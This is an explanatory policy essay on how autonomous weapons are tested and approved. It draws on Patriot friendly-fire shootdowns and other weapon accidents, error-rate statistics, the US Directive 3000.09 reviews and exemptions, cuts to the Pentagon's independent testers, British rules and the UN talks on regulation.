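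The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, and none fired again in that war. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get authorisation, so the rule prevented unintended engagements largely by taking the Patriot out of use.

### How rare the mistakes were

The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board task force counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were wrongful. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) gives 25% because it counts a third friendly-fire incident, but in that incident an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

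The coalition also flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged. The task force estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units had millions of possible opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Depending on what counts as an exposure, the same two mistakes fall into four different probability bands of the US military's hazard standard:

| Exposure | Number | Rate of wrongful engagements | Probability level |
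|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagement | 11 | 18% | Frequent |
| Day of the campaign | 30 | 1 in 15 | Probable |
| Friendly flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | Remote |
| Friendly flight for each Patriot unit | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million | Improbable |

The last two rates are too favourable because later flights were hardly exposed once the Air Force had restricted the Patriots, and no flight passed all 60 units. Even so, a very low rate of mistakes per aircraft can produce an unacceptable number in a month, especially when targets are as scarce as they were in Iraq.

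Live trials could not have measured a rate this low. To rule out a rate of 1 wrongful engagement in 20,500 flights with 95% confidence, testers would need about 61,000 flights without a failure, about 50% more than the coalition flew in the war. But they could have found the causes with far fewer flights, and in several cases they had already found them.

### What earlier tests had found

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot's software misclassified some of the objects it tracked. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Developers didn't fully correct the fault in later software, and crews didn't learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but never tested whether they could.

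The IFF was a known problem too. The Defense Science Board task force said that it had performed very poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Taken together, the accounts suggest the following comparison:

| What went wrong in 2003 | What earlier tests and exercises had covered |
|---|---|
| The software took an aircraft for a missile | Operational tests had found misclassification |
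| IFF failed to identify a friend | Exercises had shown poor performance repeatedly |
| The crew accepted the software's mistake | The Army had assumed crews would compensate, without testing it |
| Radar interference produced a false missile | Probably hard to discover before use, according to Ding |
| An order to get ready caused a launch | Commanders introduced the standby rule during the war |

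Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned against using the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the accidents seemed to prove him right. But the task force reached similar conclusions about excessive automation and trust in the software. The British board and the US Army also criticised the crews' training. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers need to track other aircraft.

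In the earlier war with Iraq, in 1991, Patriots used the automatic mode against Scud missiles and shot down no friendly aircraft, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses. The Army took this as a reason to trust the automatic mode, but the record was weak evidence, because a war without a friendly shootdown doesn't show what the system will do with different airspace, radar positions and crews.

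In 2006, the Army ran an operational test of a software upgrade designed to correct the faults found in Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns in Iraq. Hawley writes that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the standard their training was meant to achieve, so the test was a poor measure of what the software could do with expert crews, though it may have been a fair measure of what would happen in an ordinary unit. In 2017, he wrote that such incidents still occurred in Patriot tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

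Hawley also objects to how testers assessed the crews. The Army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of system performance, and testers often relied on questionnaires. Operators new to a system may be unable to report what they missed because they don't know they missed it. DOT&E still considers surveys to be often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. That is reasonable because these are partly feelings, but testers can directly observe whether a crew stops a wrongful attack.

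### Trials that crews could predict

A test can also mislead by making the crew's job too easy. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew took it for a descending fighter. People rather than the weapon decided to fire, but they still engaged an unintended target, and earlier tests had done little to reveal that risk.

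Three weeks later, government auditors published a report on Aegis testing, based on interviews from before the shootdown. As Ding recounts, they found that threats in the sea trials came only from a predictable area, and that other aircraft left before a test attack began. A crew could work out roughly when the attack would come, from where, and what type it would be, so it had little practice in deciding whether an unexpected aircraft was a threat. In the example drone's trials, an empty road would be a similar clue if range staff always cleared traffic before sending out the tanks.

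Ding gives another example of a gap between expected and actual use. In February 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in its software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Although this was a missed target rather than an unintended engagement, the drone's testers could make the same mistake by restarting its software before every trial.

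### The Phalanx and Lohatla accidents

The Phalanx is an automatic gun that many navies use to shoot down missiles at close range. During the 1991 Gulf War, by the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to decoy a missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri. If that account is right, the gun misidentified a friendly ship's countermeasure as a target, an error much like those that testers of autonomous weapons look for.

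In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer who gave the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. Human error like this counts as a failure under the directive. A rule that kept the gun from firing until the aircraft was clear would have dealt with the hazard more directly than better target recognition.

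In October 2007, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun swung out of position during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground, and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested that its computer was at fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, the gun never chose a target, although people often list the accident among failures of autonomous weapons. Thousands of dry runs to test target recognition would not have exposed a broken part in the mechanism that moves the barrels. Inspections and live firings would have been more likely to reveal the fault, and physical stops that limit where a gun can point might have prevented the deaths.

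### Recent trials of drones and vessels

Newer systems have had accidents of a different kind. In a US Navy trial off California in 2025, according to press accounts, one uncrewed boat stalled and another hit it. In a separate test that year, an uncrewed boat reportedly accelerated while under tow and capsized the boat towing it. These were failures of navigation, propulsion or control. None of the uncrewed boats was choosing a target, so the accidents provide almost no evidence about how often such vessels would attack the wrong ship.

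Control and navigation failures are still relevant to safety. A boat that doesn't respond to its controls might not respond to an abort command, and a drone that loses its position might leave its search area. But a navigation failure becomes an unintended engagement only if the weapon then uses force. Newspapers that count every crash as evidence that an autonomous weapon attacks indiscriminately are overstating the case. A company would also be overstating its case if it advertised a year without crashes as proof that its drone can recognise trucks.

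Very little of the evidence needed to estimate the rate of unintended engagements is public. An outsider would need to know how many non-targets the weapon encountered, how many of them it selected, and in what conditions. Even for the Patriot, the Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its findings, with no misclassification rates from tests. The board's full report is classified, as are the Army's inquiry reports.

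Some of the missing data may not exist even in classified records. DOT&E wants industry to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems and plans to use more data from weapons already in service. For an autonomous weapon, these records should include the vehicles it did not engage, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them.

### The argument from normal accidents

Scharre argues that testing can reduce the risk of autonomous weapons but can't eliminate it. He relies on *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from disasters such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory concerns systems that are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before people can understand it and intervene.

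At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal caused the main cooling pumps to shut down. An emergency system started, but someone had left one of its valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A pressure valve then opened as it should but stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the stuck one. Each fault was simple, but finding the combination in advance would have meant checking an enormous number of possible interactions.

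Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot shootdowns. He adds that an autonomous weapon can do more damage than a semi-autonomous one before anyone corrects it. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator already has in mind. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so the same recognition error has many more chances to cause a strike on the wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat that error until it ran out of ammunition.

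Scharre argues that thousands of weapons with the same software could all make the same mistake, whereas people in the same situation tend to make different ones. This could lead to mass attacks on friendly forces or civilians. A record of correlated trials might give little warning of such a failure.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Other researchers reply that some organisations run complex and dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They call these *high-reliability organisations*, and their examples include nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier flight decks and air traffic control centres. Such organisations defer to experienced people, even junior ones, study small failures before they become large ones, and stay wary after long periods of success. If these organisations can control the risk, complexity alone doesn't make disasters unavoidable.

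Long-serving defensive weapons give this reply some support. The Patriot had been in service for 19 years before the 2003 shootdowns, and the Phalanx has spent decades on ships with few publicly known accidents. But years in service are a poor measure of how often a weapon could have engaged the wrong target, because a Phalanx in harbour isn't selecting targets and the Patriot spent most of those 19 years in peacetime.

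The best examples may also not apply to combat. Ding notes that many of the military operations in these studies, such as flying from a carrier outside combat, protected safety from competing goals. An air-defence crew, by contrast, has to weigh the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft against the risk of letting a missile through. Hawley thinks the Army should learn from high-reliability organisations, but says that Patriot units did not meet their standard in 2003 and still didn't in 2017. Operators moved on before they became expert, and training emphasised routine drills.

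Ding finds both theories incomplete. He argues that it is too late to wait for skilled crews to manage a dangerous design, because contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the important decisions. Operators usually see the system near the end of development, when changes are expensive. His argument fits the Patriot well, but his main example of a better process is airlift-planning software, which doesn't have to identify targets.

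### Which parts of the argument hold up

The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the order that led to the F/A-18's destruction took effect before the officer who gave it understood what it would do. A test programme could easily miss an interaction like the one between the false missile and the standby rule.

The record gives much weaker support to the claim that tests miss the failures that matter. Tests and exercises had already exposed the misclassification and the unreliable IFF, and the Tornado might have survived if the Army had acted on either finding. It is therefore misleading to treat both shootdowns as unforeseeable. Hawley comes close to doing so when he calls mistakes like these normal accidents, but his own account of the earlier tests is some of the best evidence against that view.

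Scharre is right that even a rare failure becomes likely with enough exposures, but a commander deciding whether to use a weapon this month still needs to know how rare it is. At 1 wrongful engagement in 20,500 flights, the chance of at least one in 41,000 flights is about 86%. If better IFF and training had made the rate ten times lower, the chance would have been about 18%. The claim that an accident is "inevitable over a long enough time" is compatible with either figure, and no finite period without an accident could refute it.

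The fear that autonomous weapons will all fail in the same way is plausible. The Patriot record contains no mass shootdown, but it does show signs of a shared weakness. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near the radars. Differences among human operators gave less protection than Scharre's argument suggests, because the Army had trained its crews to trust the same software in the same way.

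The example drone is more loosely coupled than a Patriot battery in one respect, because it can attack only once. If a commander launches 20 drones together, a single shared fault could cause 20 wrongful attacks. Launching five and checking what they attacked before deciding about the next five would limit the wrongful attacks to five, provided someone can see the results. This takes longer and gives the enemy more time to move, but it also gives people time to intervene, which the Patriot crews largely lacked.

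## Who decides that the evidence is enough

Tests had exposed the Patriot's misclassification fault before 2003, but more test data could have saved the Tornado's crew only if someone with the power to hold the weapon back had acted on it. Directive 3000.09 gives that power over new American autonomous weapons to four senior officials, three of whom decide at each stage.

### The two senior reviews

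The first review comes before formal development, when there is a design but little to test. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest-ranking US officer) must all approve the weapon. For the second review, before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

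At the first review, the Department of Defense requires these officials to verify that the programme has plans for realistic testing, including against enemy action. They must also check that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. A weak test plan is very easy to fix at this stage. If the example drone's plan includes 300 encounters with trucks, anyone can calculate years before the first flight that even a perfect result will only rule out error rates above 1 in 100.

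Before fielding, the officials must verify that:

- testing has assessed the weapon's performance and reliability in realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement;
- the programme has shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- the controls, training and doctrine let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
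- a monitoring system is in place, and lawyers have completed a full review.

The first of these items requires an assessment but not a good result, so a thorough report that the drone attacks 1 truck in 20 would satisfy it. The officials could still refuse approval, because they must also verify that safety measures reduce failures to acceptable levels, but they decide for themselves what is acceptable.

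None of the three officials who approve fielding is an independent tester. DOT&E evaluates the testing of weapons under its oversight and has a representative on the working group that advises these officials, but the directive gives it no veto. This is partly right, because commanders and political appointees should decide whether to accept a known risk in return for a military advantage. But whether 3,000 encounters support the claimed error rate is a technical question, and officials who reject DOT&E's answer should at least have to explain why in writing.

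An approval also covers later versions of the weapon, unless changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If the approval names only "the drone", a developer can argue that it still covers almost any retrained model, which is harder to argue if the approval specifies daylight use over farmland against three named types of tank.

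### Weapons that skip the review

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment rather than people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
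- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The example drone fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for targets that nobody has selected. The Patriot's automatic mode does fit, since an aircraft counts as materiel even with a crew inside, so the weapon with the best-documented unintended engagements is exempt. The exemptions exist because a ship's crew may die if its guns have to wait for a person to approve each shot, and because navies have used such weapons for decades, although long service didn't prevent the Patriot shootdowns.

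Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the scope of the third exemption, which the department added in 2023, depends heavily on what "defending" means. A drone in enemy territory could treat almost any nearby weapon as a threat to itself. An armed robot dog that carries supplies could fight an enemy tank formation it happened to meet, endangering the crews inside.

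The 2023 text also extended the second exemption to networked defences, in which the weapon and the base it protects are in different places. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails, a distant supervisor can't see what the weapon is doing or stop it. The exemption removes the requirement for a senior official to ask beforehand what the weapon will do in that situation, but doesn't authorise the weapon to fire.

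Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic developmental and operational testing, as do weapons outside DOT&E's oversight. But when a weapon is both exempt and outside that oversight, the service that wants to use it does most of the checking of the results.

### Waivers, and what is known of actual reviews

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four officials. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver applies to the reviews, not the separate section on testing, so the drone would still be required to undergo trials, but the three officials would no longer have to confirm that the trials had taken place.

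Congress now requires the Secretary of Defense to report each waiver to its defence committees within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in the AGORA database of AI laws. The rule also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. It is a useful check, but the military could use many drones in those 30 days, and the notice doesn't have to include the weapon's testing history.

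Little is known about the reviews. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for any that did. After the 2023 update, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had needed a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of refusals to discuss particular weapons, although one senior official said in August 2023 that the new process had started.

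In July 2026, Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct official denial. A Pentagon official had come close to a denial by telling Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", a statement reprinted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Phalanx gun does select targets in its automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if the department does not count Phalanx as AI.

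The department has a good reason to keep error rates secret, because an enemy would learn from them which disguises work. That reason doesn't apply to the numbers of weapons that officials have reviewed, approved and refused. If officials had reviewed 20 weapons and refused none, for example, that would be worth knowing, and publishing it would reveal very little to an enemy.

### The missing thresholds

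The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering does not appear to have published any minimum thresholds of risk and reliability by December 2026, nearly four years after being assigned to oversee work on them. The office may have classified them or left each programme to set its own.

A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, because the harm from a wrongful attack depends heavily on the warhead and the place. Developers would also have a strong reason to choose the unit of exposure that made the threshold easiest to meet.

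But having no number causes a different problem. If officials wait until the results are in to discuss what error rate is acceptable, the programme has already spent the money, troops may be waiting, and 1 in 1,000 can come to seem acceptable because the drone achieved it. The department could avoid this without a universal threshold by requiring each programme to propose its own at the first review, along with the unit of exposure and the required confidence. Officials would then have to change the threshold openly to approve a weapon that failed to meet it.

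### Linking test results to acceptable risk

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. The directive doesn't require one by name, but the officials need something like it because they can't predict what will happen on a mission from an error rate on a test range alone.

Suppose they will accept a wrongful attack on at most 1 flight in 100. Even if they were independent, the drone's 3,000 clean encounters still allow a risk of almost 5% on a flight past 50 trucks, so the drone fails. The team then adds a supervising crew and restricts the drone to quieter areas:

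| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The drone selects at most 1 truck in 1,000 | 3,000 clean encounters | The trucks and conditions were typical |
| The crew misses at most 36% of these errors | Crews stopped 31 of 40 staged errors | Real errors are as easy to notice, and the radio link works |
| A flight passes at most 25 trucks | Traffic counts from reconnaissance footage | Traffic stays the same |

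The crews missed 9 errors out of 40, or 22.5%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 36%. The risk per flight is then at most:

0.001 × 0.36 × 25 = 0.009, or 0.9%

That is just inside the limit. But the first two claims each have a 95% bound, so the team is guaranteed only about 90% confidence that both are true.

Writing the argument down is useful mainly because it shows what the approval depends on. If the link fails, the crew can't intervene and the risk rises to about 2.5%. The officials should therefore require the drone to break off and return when it loses contact, and the testers should check that it does. If a commander sends it past 200 trucks, the risk is about 7% even with the crew watching.

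People can also use an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it. The drone's assurance case needs a reviewer whose job is to find weak assumptions and who loses nothing if the programme stops.

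### Cuts to the independent testers

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, is supposed to assess the evidence independently. Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and the largest programmes can't go into full production until the director has reported on their operational tests.

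In May 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. His order described some of the office's work as redundant, and the department expected to save about $300 million a year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

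The argument for the cuts is that each service's own operational test agency already plans and runs the trials, so DOT&E duplicates some of the work. That duplication is partly deliberate, because the test agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon, and its officers may later work for people whose programmes they have criticised. With half the staff, DOT&E must either oversee fewer programmes or spend less time on each. The gaps it found in other programmes' testing in fiscal 2025 suggest that it still had plenty of work to do, though they don't show that the cuts caused those problems.

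The staff who help programmes to follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI are also scarce. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The 10 included tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials responsible didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and four said their requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. The division that helps teach the guidelines was allowed to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February.

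The answers on monitoring are worrying, even though the sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. An autonomous weapon can't pass its second review without a monitoring system, and building one in from the start is much easier than adding it later.

### The overdue directive and the bills in Congress

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. No new text was public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide, although the department may be working from a draft.

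The memorandum could loosen or tighten the new directive. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI, but it also wants AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and requires testing to assure this. It ordered standard testing methods for national security AI within 120 days, and a plan for computing resources that should include a test range for such systems, if Congress pays for it. It also ordered annual reviews of the directive, which makes sense for a fast-changing technology, but means that the rules could change every year during a five-year test programme.

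A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to Hegseth that compressed testing could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to get that country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. A test team could test for this by having the opposing force try to make the drone attack a bus, as well as try to make it miss the tanks.

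Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a drone that might attack them, but their own safety gives them less reason to notice that it attacks too many lorries on the enemy's side of the front.

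The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the existing review process into law. Liang reports that it would also set criteria for testing and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Two other provisions would produce evidence that testers now lack. Weapons would have to record their target selection data and logic, and a central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If several programmes used the same vehicle recogniser, a near miss in one could alert the teams running the others.

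The bill would also require weapons to allow human supervision and include a way to stop an engagement. If Congress applied this strictly, the example drone would need a link that survives jamming, or would have to stop attacking when it lost contact. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, leaving the details to the department. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress.

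Another part of the Senate bill could weaken independent testing. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth has started to set up a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A specialist command would probably understand drones better than a general test agency. But if its success is measured by how many drones it fields, its testers will need protection from pressure by their commander.

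### The case for speed

Some of the pressure to test less comes from a legitimate concern that soldiers may die while a weapon that could have protected them waits for approval. Suppose another month of testing has an 8% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 30 civilians. That month would save 2.4 lives on average. If the weapon would save five soldiers a month, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

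The sum is only as reliable as its inputs, and the people who estimate them often want the weapon. It also treats soldiers' and civilians' lives as interchangeable, although the soldiers are on the side that makes the decision and the civilians may not be. The army usually has a third option, which is to use the weapon first in areas with almost no civilian traffic while testing continues.

Militaries also learn things in the field that they cannot learn on a test range, such as how a real enemy hides its tanks. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". That possible need is a reason to start testing early, but it doesn't show whether a particular drone can tell a tank from a lorry.

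Hegseth has already applied the argument for speed to weapons that stop drones. His memorandum of 28 September 2026 tells approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement, lists the main changes:

- Authorities should give interim or conditional approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
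- Services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need.

Many of these counter-drone systems are not autonomous weapons, and some only jam a drone's signals. But an operator-supervised gun that defends a base against drones would be exempt from the senior review, so its safety review matters more.

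The ban on repeating reviews is sensible when the conditions are the same, because a second review adds little. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. A gun that is safe at a desert base may not be safe at one beside an airport, where light aircraft fly nearby and rounds that miss will land among houses. Interim approvals also have merit, provided they restrict where and how troops use the weapon and expire on a fixed date.

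The rules on refusals are harder to defend. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, according to ExecutiveGov. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memorandum from November has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Written reasons are good practice, but approvals need them too. If only refusals create paperwork and draw attention, a tired official with a doubtful test report will tend to approve the request.

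### British rules and legal reviews

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The rules cover military AI in general, from office software to weapons, and require teams to manage each system's risks throughout its life. British policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" both leave much to the interpretation of whoever applies them.

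British defence has long used safety cases, and under its safety rules, programmes should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". This means a team must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a cheap heat sensor would halve the drone's wrongful attacks, the team should fit it, even if the error rate is already tolerable. The American directive's definition would let the team stop once the rate was acceptable. However, the British principle comes from workplace safety law and was not designed for civilians in an enemy's country, so extending it to them would be a policy choice.

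Britain also has a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

A lawyer reviewing the drone has to ask whether troops can direct it at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires. The answer depends heavily on test data, but the law sets no maximum error rate. The lawyer might find the drone lawful over farmland and unlawful in a town, but only if the testers reported results for each separately. A legal review can't replace the commander's judgement, because whether the expected civilian harm is excessive depends on the particular attack.

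Article 36 is a weak international check because each state reviews its own weapons, few publish the results, and many are not known to hold regular reviews.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, they endorsed 11 non-binding principles. One calls for assessing and reducing risk during the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use new technology, but it sets no standard of proof.

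The treaty's review conference in November 2026 agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a proposal.

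Even a binding duty to test would be hard to enforce. A government could declare that its drone had passed realistic trials, and other countries could not check this without data that it would almost certainly classify. They might learn more from agreed rules on what a test report must contain, such as the number of encounters with non-targets and any untested conditions, even if each government showed the report only to its own parliament.

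### Uses that no test result could justify

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that directly target people. Testing matters a great deal to the first ban, because good trials are one of the few ways to show that a weapon's behaviour is predictable. Testing is almost irrelevant to the second ban, which would cover any autonomous weapon that directly targets people, even one that rarely makes mistakes.

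One reason supporters give for the second ban is that machines can't make the assessments that the law requires. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office has raised this concern. The claim is partly about performance, which tests could in principle measure, but the tests would be very difficult. A surrendering soldier may differ from one who is still fighting only by a gesture that lasts a second. Few armies could stage enough realistic surrenders to show that a weapon nearly always recognises them.

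Another reason is moral. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Someone can hold this view without disputing any test result. The main reply is that banning a well-tested weapon would lead to more civilian deaths if the weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in its place. This is a serious objection, but it depends on a fair comparison with soldiers in the same conditions, which a test of the weapon alone doesn't provide.

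The human rights office also warns that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people. A careful army's test results don't address this risk, because people who copied its drone would not have to copy its restrictions, supervision or testing.
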